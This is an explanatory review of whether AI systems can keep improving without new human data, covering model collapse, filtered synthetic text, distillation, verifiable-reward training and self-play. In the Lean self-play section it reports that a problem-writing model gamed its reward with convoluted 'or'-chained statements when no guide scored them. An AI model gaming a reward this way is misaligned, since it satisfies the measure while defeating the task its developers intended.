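The implications for a self-improvement loop with no new human data depend on what drove the progress. If most of it came from algorithms that need less data, automated researchers could look for more of them, and each one they found would get more out of the existing text. If most of it came from larger training runs, a shortage of chips would slow the loop down, and more data would not prevent that.

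If better data was the main source of improvement, automated researchers would have to improve the data themselves, and filtering existing text may be a one-time gain. Improvements from paying experts would end when the experts stopped supplying new work. The exception is data that models can make for themselves. Epoch AI raises the possibility of a software intelligence explosion driven just by better RL environments, without saying how likely this is. Overall, the review finds an explosion less likely than before, mainly because of the need for training compute, but puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient in one year at about 15%.

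### How much data people need

Human learning is the strongest evidence that much better algorithms are possible. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary widely, but a typical one is a few million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age thirteen. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, at least 250,000 times as many.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns chemistry, law and dozens of languages. A fairer comparison would train the model on as many words as a child encounters. The 100 million tokens in the Slowrun contest are about 75 million words. After 960 passes through them, the best system from Mandal and colleagues answered 49% of the questions correctly on an easy school science test, where guessing would give about 25%. The comparison is still imperfect, since the system learned from random web pages and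 nobody taught it. But a child who has encountered the same number of words can also hold a conversation, follow instructions and learn a new game from a short explanation.

The gap between a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice and the data that Waymo's cars needed is also hard to interpret. Part of the gap exists because Waymo's cars have to meet a higher safety standard than new drivers, who crash often. A seventeen-year-old also brings roughly 90,000 waking hours of earlier experience to learning to drive.

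One objection to the comparison is that people learn from far more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a young child takes in as much data through the eyes as a language model does from text. If each eye takes in about a megabyte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes. DeepSeek's training text, at four bytes per token, comes to about 130 trillion bytes.

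However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner can use, because most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. Children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently, so language does not require all that visual data. The objection is stronger for driving or handling objects, where the relevant experience is visual and physical. AI systems may need more recordings of the world to learn those skills.

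Another objection is that evolution has already done much of the learning, through hundreds of millions of years of selection on the brain, so it is misleading to count only what the child hears. But the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes, and only part of that affects the brain. The parameters of V4-Pro would take up about a thousand times as much space even at four bits each. So evolution can't have passed on anything like a library of facts, though it could have passed on a good way of learning and some instincts about what deserves attention.

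If so, evolution was more like the research that finds a learning algorithm than the data the algorithm learns from. A self-improving AI might do that research without new human text, and Tom Davidson expects automated researchers to find a better algorithm. The genome's small size suggests that such an algorithm could be compact, but it doesn't show how hard the algorithm would be to find. Evolution tested its designs on vast numbers of animals that had to survive in the real world. Automated researchers would need enough computing power to test theirs, and a brain-like method might run badly on today's chips.

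An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would still need some examples of each new skill. Surgeons need years of supervised operations, despite everything they already know.

### Learning within a prompt

Language models already learn some things from very few examples in the prompt. A user can show a model three invented words with their meanings, and the model will use them correctly in the next sentence. As it processes the prompt, the model computes temporary internal values from the examples, and these affect what it predicts next, but its parameters don't change. Training, by contrast, makes small permanent changes to the parameters and usually needs many examples to teach a new skill reliably.

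In 2024, Google tested its model Gemini 1.5 Pro on Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. With a grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in its prompt, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. By that measure, it used data as efficiently as a person on a new task.

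The same fact can also be more useful in a prompt than in a training set. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements, for example that a certain person had composed a certain piece of music. The models could then say what the person had composed, but mostly failed when asked who had composed the piece. They answered that question easily when the statement was in the prompt.

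Learning within a prompt still depends on an enormous amount of earlier training. Gemini could make sense of a grammar book because it had already learned from text in many other languages. Learning within a prompt therefore reduces the human data needed for each new skill, but not the data needed to build the model. It can also fail when the new skill has little in common with the training data.

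A model also starts each new conversation without what it learned this way, and even a long prompt holds only a small fraction of what a person learns in a career. Developers can save notes and put them into later prompts, but the model then has to process them every time, and they leave less room for the task. An automated researcher might have to reread the records of thousands of failed experiments before proposing its next experiment.

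A more lasting solution would be to move such lessons into the model's parameters while keeping the efficiency of the prompt. Training on the original document alone often gives uneven results, as the experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests. Training on many restatements of the same facts works better, and a model can write them far more cheaply than a person can.

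## Training on text that models write

Models that can restate documents can also write new ones, and if this synthetic data could replace human text, the size of the web would no longer limit training. The main objection is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Developers can mostly avoid the conditions that cause collapse, but this doesn't guarantee that each model will be better than the last, as a self-improvement loop requires.

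### Collapse in the simplest case

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is about the simplest model there is. It has two parameters, the mean and the variance, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Suppose a statistician draws $n$ samples from a true distribution, fits a bell curve to them, discards them, draws $n$ new ones from the fitted curve, and repeats. Each fitted curve stands for a model, and the samples drawn from it stand for the text used to train the next model.

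The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures spread around the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. After $k$ rounds the expected variance is

$$E[\sigma_k^2] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{k} \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% each round. About 37% is left after 100 rounds, and 0.004% after 1,000. Most runs end up below this average because a few runs with high variance raise it, and a typical run has only about 13% left after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, and nothing corrects it because no later round uses the original samples.

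*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance shrinks to zero even if every round corrects the underestimate by using an unbiased estimate. Sampling error multiplies the variance by a random factor each round. Even if those factors average 1, the losses outweigh the gains, since a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original.

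When models train on text that other models wrote, rare material disappears first. If one document in a thousand describes some technique, a random sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If a model learns only from a sample that misses the technique, it won't appear in that model's output or in the output of its successors. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data. Synthetic text therefore loses rare material before its quality visibly declines. This is a serious problem for AI research, because some of the most valuable knowledge is also the least written about.

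### What happened to language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each stretch of 64 tokens from the collection and had it write the next 64. They fine-tuned the next generation of the model on this generated text, which was the same size as the original collection, and repeated the process.

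Later generations still learned part of the task but predicted real articles less well. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that the models were merely repeating themselves, so they penalised repetition, but this made the results worse. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

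The experiment shows that collapse can happen in language models, but it was an unusually harsh test. In the main version, each generation discarded all the human text, and nobody filtered the output. The models also generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of choosing at random among plausible ones. This makes the text less varied even before the next model trains on it.

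### Adding synthetic text to human text

Companies have little reason to throw away the human text they already own. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of using synthetic text: replacing the previous training set with each model's output, and adding that output to a growing pool that still contained the original data.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) describes training small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, each new model predicted the original kind of story less well than the one before. When the output was added to the earlier data, later models did as well as the first or slightly better. The larger training set did not explain the difference, because purely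 synthetic sets of the same size still led to decline, though a slower one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original "real" stories, so the experiment never used human text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let $T$ be the number of examples added in each round, $d$ the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. After $n$ rounds, the expected errors are

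$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

If each round's data replaces the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates instead, the data from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the pool at that point, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much error. The total error therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times its starting level.

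The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error, assuming many more examples than parameters. The last row shows what the error would have been with real data.

| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic set only, fixed size | 10 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic set only, as large as the accumulated pool | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic sets | 1.55 | 1.63 |
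| Real data only, as much as the accumulated pool | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In this model, accumulation prevents collapse, but the synthetic data still doesn't help. Training once on the original data and stopping would give an error of 1, lower than 1.63. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise describes earlier work in which accumulated synthetic data led to a worse final model than real data alone.

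The last two rows also show why researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that keeps growing without limit, which accumulation does prevent. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it to mean error well above what the same amount of natural data would give, and by that definition the third row is a severe collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. The definition based on comparison with natural data is the relevant one for judging whether synthetic text can replace missing human text.

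Accumulation may not preserve everything. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

### Why an outside check changes the result

All these experiments used the models' output without filtering it. In practice, developers usually discard the worst of it, and training on the rest can improve a model instead of making it worse.

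Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show why with a mathematical task. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that characterise it. The model's first answer was within 1% of the correct one 20.2% of the time. When it proposed 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time, so the model could often produce a good answer without being able to recognise it.

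Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on ten million unfiltered answers, fifty times the size of the original training set, was worse than the first model. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. By their figures, even a checker that kept every right answer and removed a little under half of the wrong ones was about good enough for the new model to match the first.

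They also derived a condition for a simpler problem, in which every example belongs to one of two categories. Suppose the generator mislabels a fraction $p$ of the examples, and the filter keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the right labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the new model learns the correct rule if

$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi$$

so that right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A generator that is wrong 80% of the time can still teach a perfect student if the filter keeps right labels more than four times as often as wrong ones. The result assumes that the filter treats each example independently. A real checker may miss the same kind of mistake every time, and more data can't correct that.

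In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues used Llama-2 to write summaries of news articles and kept the eighth that shared the most words with human summaries of the same articles. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the human summaries, but somebody still had to write a summary of every article. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 did, but when it chose which summaries to keep, the results were about as good as with random selection. Llama-2's own selections led to some improvement, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the new articles, since the original model had trained on only an eighth of the articles.

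Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when an imperfect checker filters synthetic training data for many rounds. They proved for linear regression that the filtering gradually moves the model towards the checker's estimate. Suppose the true value is 0, the checker's estimate is 1, and each round moves the model halfway to that estimate. A model that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.25, which halves its error. The next round takes it to 0.625, which is further from the truth than where it began, and later rounds bring it closer to 1. A stricter filter gets it there sooner but doesn't change where it ends up.

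Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains in image generation. Their model started with only 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own output that a checker rated best. On a standard measure of image error, it reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without filtering, it got much worse. However, the checker had been trained on all 60,000 pictures, so the generator was learning indirectly from human data already collected. Checkers trained on less data led to smaller gains or none.

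Filtering model-written text with an outside check can add information that the unfiltered text lacks, but only as much as the check contains. A program that tests answers exactly can keep doing so as models improve. A checker trained on human judgements also passes its mistakes on to models trained on the text it approves.

### Does a closed loop have to degenerate?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, tries to turn collapse into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. In his model, a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the training signal in round $t$ comes from outside, and the rest comes from the current model. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q_t$ the model's, the next model is fitted to the mixture

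$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

Zenil argues that the loop degenerates if $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero. One reason is the loss of rare material, since a finite sample misses some of what the model could have produced. The other is drift. If $\mu_t$ is the model's average output, $\mu_P$ the true average and $\xi_t$ the random error from one round of training, then

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t + \alpha_t\,\mu_P + \xi_t$$

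The outside signal pulls the model back towards the truth, with a strength that depends on $\alpha_t$. If the error in each round has a variance of 1, the variance of the total drift settles at about 5 with a constant 10% of outside signal and at about 50 with 1%. With no outside signal, the variance grows without limit. Zenil adds that a model computed only from its predecessor's output can't contain more information about the true distribution than its predecessor did, although computation might still make that information more useful.

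The argument depends on at least three assumptions: the outside signal vanishes, training consists of imitating the mixture, and the synthetic part is a limited sample from the current model alone. Real training pipelines don't clearly meet any of them.

Human text could become a small share of all the text a company has. If the company started with equal amounts of human and synthetic text, and the human text grew 5% a year while the synthetic text grew 2.5-fold, the human share would be about 1% after five years. The 2.5-fold rate is roughly how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing. But the company could choose to train on the human text several times and leave out most of the synthetic text, as DeepSeek already does with mass-produced web pages.

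Training also involves more than imitation. Developers reward models for passing unit tests, and Zenil himself counts feedback from simulators and answers that an external checker has validated as outside signal. He objects that open-ended fields have no perfect checker, and that a learned checker would itself degenerate. The experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Yi and colleagues support part of this objection, because they show that an imperfect checker eventually limits progress, but they also show that it can improve a model a good deal first.

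The third assumption is easy to overlook. Zenil treats the accumulation of real data as a case in which the outside share stays above zero. But in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the original data made up $1/n$ of the pool after $n$ rounds, a share that falls towards zero, and the error in their regression model still stayed bounded. The older synthetic sets still carried information about the original data. Larger samples also help. If the statistician in the bell-curve example doubled the sample each round, starting from 100, the expected variance would fall by no more than about 2% in total, even with no real data after the first round.

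*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a theoretical example of a loop that doesn't degrade. Generations of simple networks learn from each other's output and can settle on a stable, structured set of data. Deep linear networks are much simpler than language models, so this shows only that such loops don't always degrade.

Zenil describes his result as conditional and accepts that systems with a lasting outside signal can improve. His step from the theorem to the intelligence explosion is weaker, because he assumes that a more autonomous system would depend less and less on outside signal. A system that needs no people can still get feedback from other sources. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines self-improvement as an automated loop without continuous human supervision,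 but allows automatic checkers and teacher models. An AI company with no human staff could still run programs and measure the results of experiments. The theorem would apply if the company's models only imitated their own text.

### Rewording and expanding human text

The most practical uses of synthetic text start from something a person wrote. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model reword web pages, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Models trained on both the original and reworded pages learned about three times as fast as models trained on the originals alone. Each reworded page takes most of its facts from the human-written page in the prompt, so errors don't build up from one generation to the next.

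Rewording scarce text can also work better than repeating it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested this in 2025 for its model Kimi K2. Ten passes over encyclopedia text led to a score of about 24% on a test of short factual questions, while a single pass over ten different rewordings of the same text led to about 29%.

The best training mix seems to include a good deal of human text. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third text reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training only on reworded text was no faster than training on web text, and model-written textbook-style text gave worse results on many subjects. The best share of reworded text was often around 30%, though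 it varied with model size and the amount of data.

No single ratio of real to synthetic data is likely to work everywhere. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stable training needs a large enough share of real data, but the share needed depends on the quality of the synthetic data. The ratio could also change as models write better text. Kang and colleagues found that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters were not reliably better, which is some evidence that larger models alone won't change the ratio quickly.

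When a third of the training text is synthetic, the training set is only 1.5 times as large as the human text in it. The faster learning suggests a larger benefit, but it overstates the saving in human data because the models that reworded the text had already trained on far more human text than the models that learned from it. People had also helped teach the rewording models to follow instructions.

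*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, deals with both small collections and the need for such a teacher. For small collections, Yang developed EntiGraph, in which one model lists the people, places and ideas in a document and writes about how they relate, and a second model trains on the result. A document with 50 items has 1,225 pairs, each of which can be the subject of a new passage. This gives the second model many ways to learn facts that the original may have stated only once. The method could help a company that has a few thousand pages of specialist records and no way to get more.

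A strong model might add knowledge that was not in the document when it writes the new text, so some of the benefit could come from the model instead of the method. Yang therefore also tested a weaker model. With either model, the method can't supply what the records leave out, such as a procedure that nobody wrote down.

Yang's other method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, starts with a fixed collection of human text and finds pairs of related documents, such as two explanations of the same theorem. A model learns to write one document of a pair when given the other, then uses this skill to write new documents from the whole collection. The method doesn't need a finished model as a teacher. Yang reports that pre-training works better with these documents than without them when both use the same amount of computing power.

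The improvement is possible because ordinary pre-training makes little use of the relationships between separate documents. Two explanations of a theorem share an idea, and a model that can turn one into the other has learned something about that idea. The synthetic documents contain this knowledge in a form that the next model can learn from. This method is the closest of those here to a self-improvement loop that needs no new human text. But the information still comes from the original collection, so a model that repeated the process would presumably gain less each time.

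### Distillation and self-generation

Many successes of synthetic data involve distillation from a stronger model. In January 2025, DeepSeek compared this with self-improvement, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. One copy trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, while the other practised by itself on problems with solutions that could be checked automatically. On a difficult mathematics competition, the distilled copy scored 72.6%, the self-trained copy 47.0% and R1 79.8%.

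Distillation worked better for the smaller model, but it depended on R1, which had to gain its skills another way. The leading company has no stronger model to distill from, so results like this one are weak evidence of how quickly it can advance.

Distillation can still speed up the leader's research. If a company transfers its best model's skills to a model that needs a tenth as much computing power, it can run ten times as many automated researchers on the same chips. In the models of the research loop, this counts as better software and could contribute to an acceleration. But distillation would not teach those researchers any skill that the best model lacked.

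To go further, a model has to produce training examples that are better than its usual output. One way is to use more computing power on each example. Kim and colleagues did this on a small scale when they distilled ensembles into a single model. A model can also generate more reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. In the eigenvalue experiment, 50 attempts could have tripled the share of right answers, but only if something outside the model had picked out the right ones.

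A few lines of code can check a model's answer to an eigenvalue problem. The model can write 50 versions of a plan for a year of AI research almost as easily as it can answer that problem, but finding the best plan may require an experienced researcher or running the experiments.

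## Practice on tasks that can be checked automatically

A system can surpass its teachers if it can recognise good answers that neither it nor they could reliably produce. Recognising an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a computer can instantly check whether two large prime numbers give a particular product by multiplying them, but finding the primes from the product alone can take longer than anyone could wait.

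### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, combined self-play and search with an exact rule for winning. Its neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability $p(a)$ for each legal move $a$ and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before moving, the program runs about 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far. The share of simulations that each move receives, $\pi(a)$, is a better guide than the network's first impression because it reflects what happens several moves later. When the game ends, the rules give the true result, $z$. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, training then reduces

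$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The first term improves the forecasts. The second trains the network to favour, without searching, the moves it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from the improved network and finds even better moves.

Search added a great deal of strength. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the standard rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

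AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training. A person who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000. The method needed far more experience than a person does, but each game required only computing power. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent exactly as strong as itself, so the practice was never far too easy or too hard. A language model practising mathematics or programming has no such opponent, so it needs a supply of suitably difficult tasks as well as a way to check its answers.

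### How a model learns from a check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task such as a competition problem with a known answer. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Suppose the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts is

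$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

With 16 attempts it would be only 28%. In a common version of the method, the strength of the adjustment for attempt $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of the 100 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Each success then gets a value of +7 and each failure −0.14, so each success affects training much more than each failure. Once training has raised the success rate to 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. But if every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

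DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that practice on automatically checked tasks could raise a model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model, R1-Zero, had previously had only pre-training and was given no demonstrations of reasoning, but people still supplied the training problems and their answers.

The method extracts little information from each attempt. A pass or fail carries one bit if the two are equally likely, and less otherwise. At a 2% success rate, it carries 0.14 bits on average. If each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, the figure Erdil and colleagues used to estimate the cost of training tasks, 100 attempts take 50 million tokens and yield about 14 bits. A 2025 experiment by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines is consistent with this. Reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well when it adjusted only a tiny add-on to the model as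 when it adjusted every parameter.

Counting bits understates the value of this training, since learning that a proof strategy works may matter more than learning many details of wording. But each lesson takes more computation as tasks get longer, and important research tasks can take days or weeks. Scoring intermediate steps would help if someone could judge which steps were good.

### Models that write their own tasks

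In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve the tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system then hides one of the three parts, the model has to work it out from the other two, and Python checks the answer. When the input is missing, any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

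If the model solves a proposed task in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, it receives a reward for proposing it of

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best tasks by this measure are those it solves rarely but not never.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters trained this way rose from 24% to 39% on a set of mathematics tests and from 57% to 62% on programming tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected tasks. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving on tasks like those they had practised.

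Human-made problems still had some advantages. PRIME-Zero started from the same coding model and was trained on 484,000 curated problems. It reached 46% in mathematics, but its programming score fell to 37%. With a Llama model, self-written tasks added 3.2 points on average, while human-made problems added 4.5.

The "zero" in the title refers only to the practice tasks. People wrote most of the text and code the starting model had learned from, chose the three forms of task, and built the Python interpreter. Zhao and colleagues also supplied one example program, which just returned its input, but they say the model could have started without it.

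*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also did not use Python. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger is rewarded most for questions on which half the answers match the most common one, and the Solver trains on questions on which between three and seven do. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics tests rose from about 43% to between 49% and 50% over three rounds, then fell to about 46.5% in the fourth. Smaller models also declined after early gains, and the smallest peaked after a single round.

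One cause was that the majority answer was wrong more often as the questions got harder. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. This can't be the whole explanation, because by another judge's count, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its training answers were right, while the largest was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse also contributed.

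### Why the gains stop

Such a loop can fail because its tasks or its rewards are bad. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the two causes separately in *Survive or Collapse*, using a loop much like the one in *Absolute Zero*. In some runs, a task could enter the training set only if its program ran without errors and gave the same output twice. In those runs, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its other answers.

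Without that filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward Pu and colleagues tried, even comparison with Python's real output. The model had begun to write programs whose output changed from run to run, so there was no stable answer to compare against. Accuracy barely fell when they let through a random 20% of the programs that failed the check, but it collapsed at 40%.

The filter made the loop stable, but the model had still stopped learning by about step 440. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly while it reused old tasks. By the time it stopped, fewer than 1% of its new tasks were both valid and suitably difficult. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

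Some other systems use outside material from the start. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to the R-Zero loop. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a search agent without human-written questions, but the agent practises with a search tool that returns results from outside the model. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) gives a general explanation for the stalls: a loop lasts only if its new tasks keep adding information that the model can learn, which requires actively seeking information.

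### The gap between generating and verifying

When no outside check exists, a model can still improve if it judges answers better than it produces them. In 2024 Yuda Song and colleagues called this difference the generation–verification gap. In the simplest case, a model answers correctly with probability $a$, and its own filter keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the right answers and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. The gap is the gain in accuracy from filtering:

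$$\frac{a\phi}{a\phi + (1-a)\psi} - a$$

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time. If it keeps 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, 60% of the answers it keeps are right, which is 10 points above its original accuracy. If it keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, this gap is zero, however many attempts it makes.

Song and colleagues found that the gap, suitably measured, grew with the computing power used in pre-training. They found almost no gap on factual questions. A model that can't give the date of a battle can't check a proposed date either. When they repeated the cycle of filtering and training, the gains stopped after two or three rounds and the answers became less varied. Under the formula, repeated rounds would bring accuracy ever closer to 100%. A real model presumably falls short because a growing share of its remaining mistakes pass its own filter.

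A model's confidence, or a vote among its answers, is an even weaker check. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived mathematically that training on such signals only reinforces the answers a model already favours. If a model gives the same answer to a problem 60% of the time, rewarding the majority answer moves it towards giving that answer every time, whether or not it is right. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method of this kind. When it fell depended more on the starting model than on the engineering, and training on a very small set of problems avoided the fall. Rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one produced steadier gains, though He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

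Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round restarted progress. They rank the available checks from most to least reliable: proof checkers, software tests, models trained or instructed to act as judges, and a model's confidence in itself. Self-improvement has tended to be stronger with more reliable checks, though Chen and colleagues did not measure this pattern.

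### Proofs checked by computer

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually long self-play run in Lean. The run started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs, and it used 3,323 target problems, from school to undergraduate level.

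In each round the Solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target still unsolved, a Conjecturer writes a related but easier problem for the Solver to practise on. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a measure of difficulty, so a problem must do well on both to earn a high reward.

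After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model because it had about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. In fewer than 80 rounds, the self-play system passed the limit that a fitted curve predicted for the best of those runs, and its own predicted limit was 7% higher.

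People originally wrote the problems, and software translated them into Lean. Lean verified each proof, but it did not verify that the translated statement matched the original problem. Bailey and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to remove statements that translation errors seemed to have made unprovable. A mistranslated statement that was still provable could remain, and a correct proof of it would count as a success.

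The Guide was essential. Without it, the Conjecturer learned to earn its reward with long, convoluted statements, more than 80% of which ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or". These statements had the right success rate but did not help with the targets. Leaving the Conjecturer untrained didn't work well either, because the Solver soon ran out of things to learn from it.

People had to tell the Guide what a good problem looks like. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the problems generated during a long trial run, then rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. *CompassPlay* (2026), which uses the same 3,323 theorems, replaces this judgement with a measurement. It rewards a new problem if training on it would change the Solver's parameters in a similar direction to training on a verified proof of a related target.

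### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Self-improvement by practice has a limit if practice only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether this is the case by giving models many attempts at each problem. On a single attempt, models trained with verifiable rewards did better than the original models. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems.

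Suppose, for example, that a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts, however, the original model almost certainly solves the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly raise the odds of solutions the original model could already find, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

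One objection is that some of the original models' successes were lucky. Answers in one of the competitions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only answers with sound reasoning, the original model no longer had an advantage when given many attempts. But luck can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess practically never passes the tests.

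Another objection is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, but on some mathematics problems, training did not widen the range the model could solve. Lifan Yuan and colleagues identified one way new abilities can arise. They taught a model a set of invented functions one at a time, then rewarded it for correctly combining two. It could then handle longer combinations it had never practised.

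The run by Bailey and colleagues is newer evidence that practice can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Their self-play system solved more targets than the untrained model did in repeated attempts, which is almost the comparison Yue and colleagues asked for. But they counted a target as solved if any version of the model had proved it, so the result doesn't show that the final version could still prove everything the earlier ones could.

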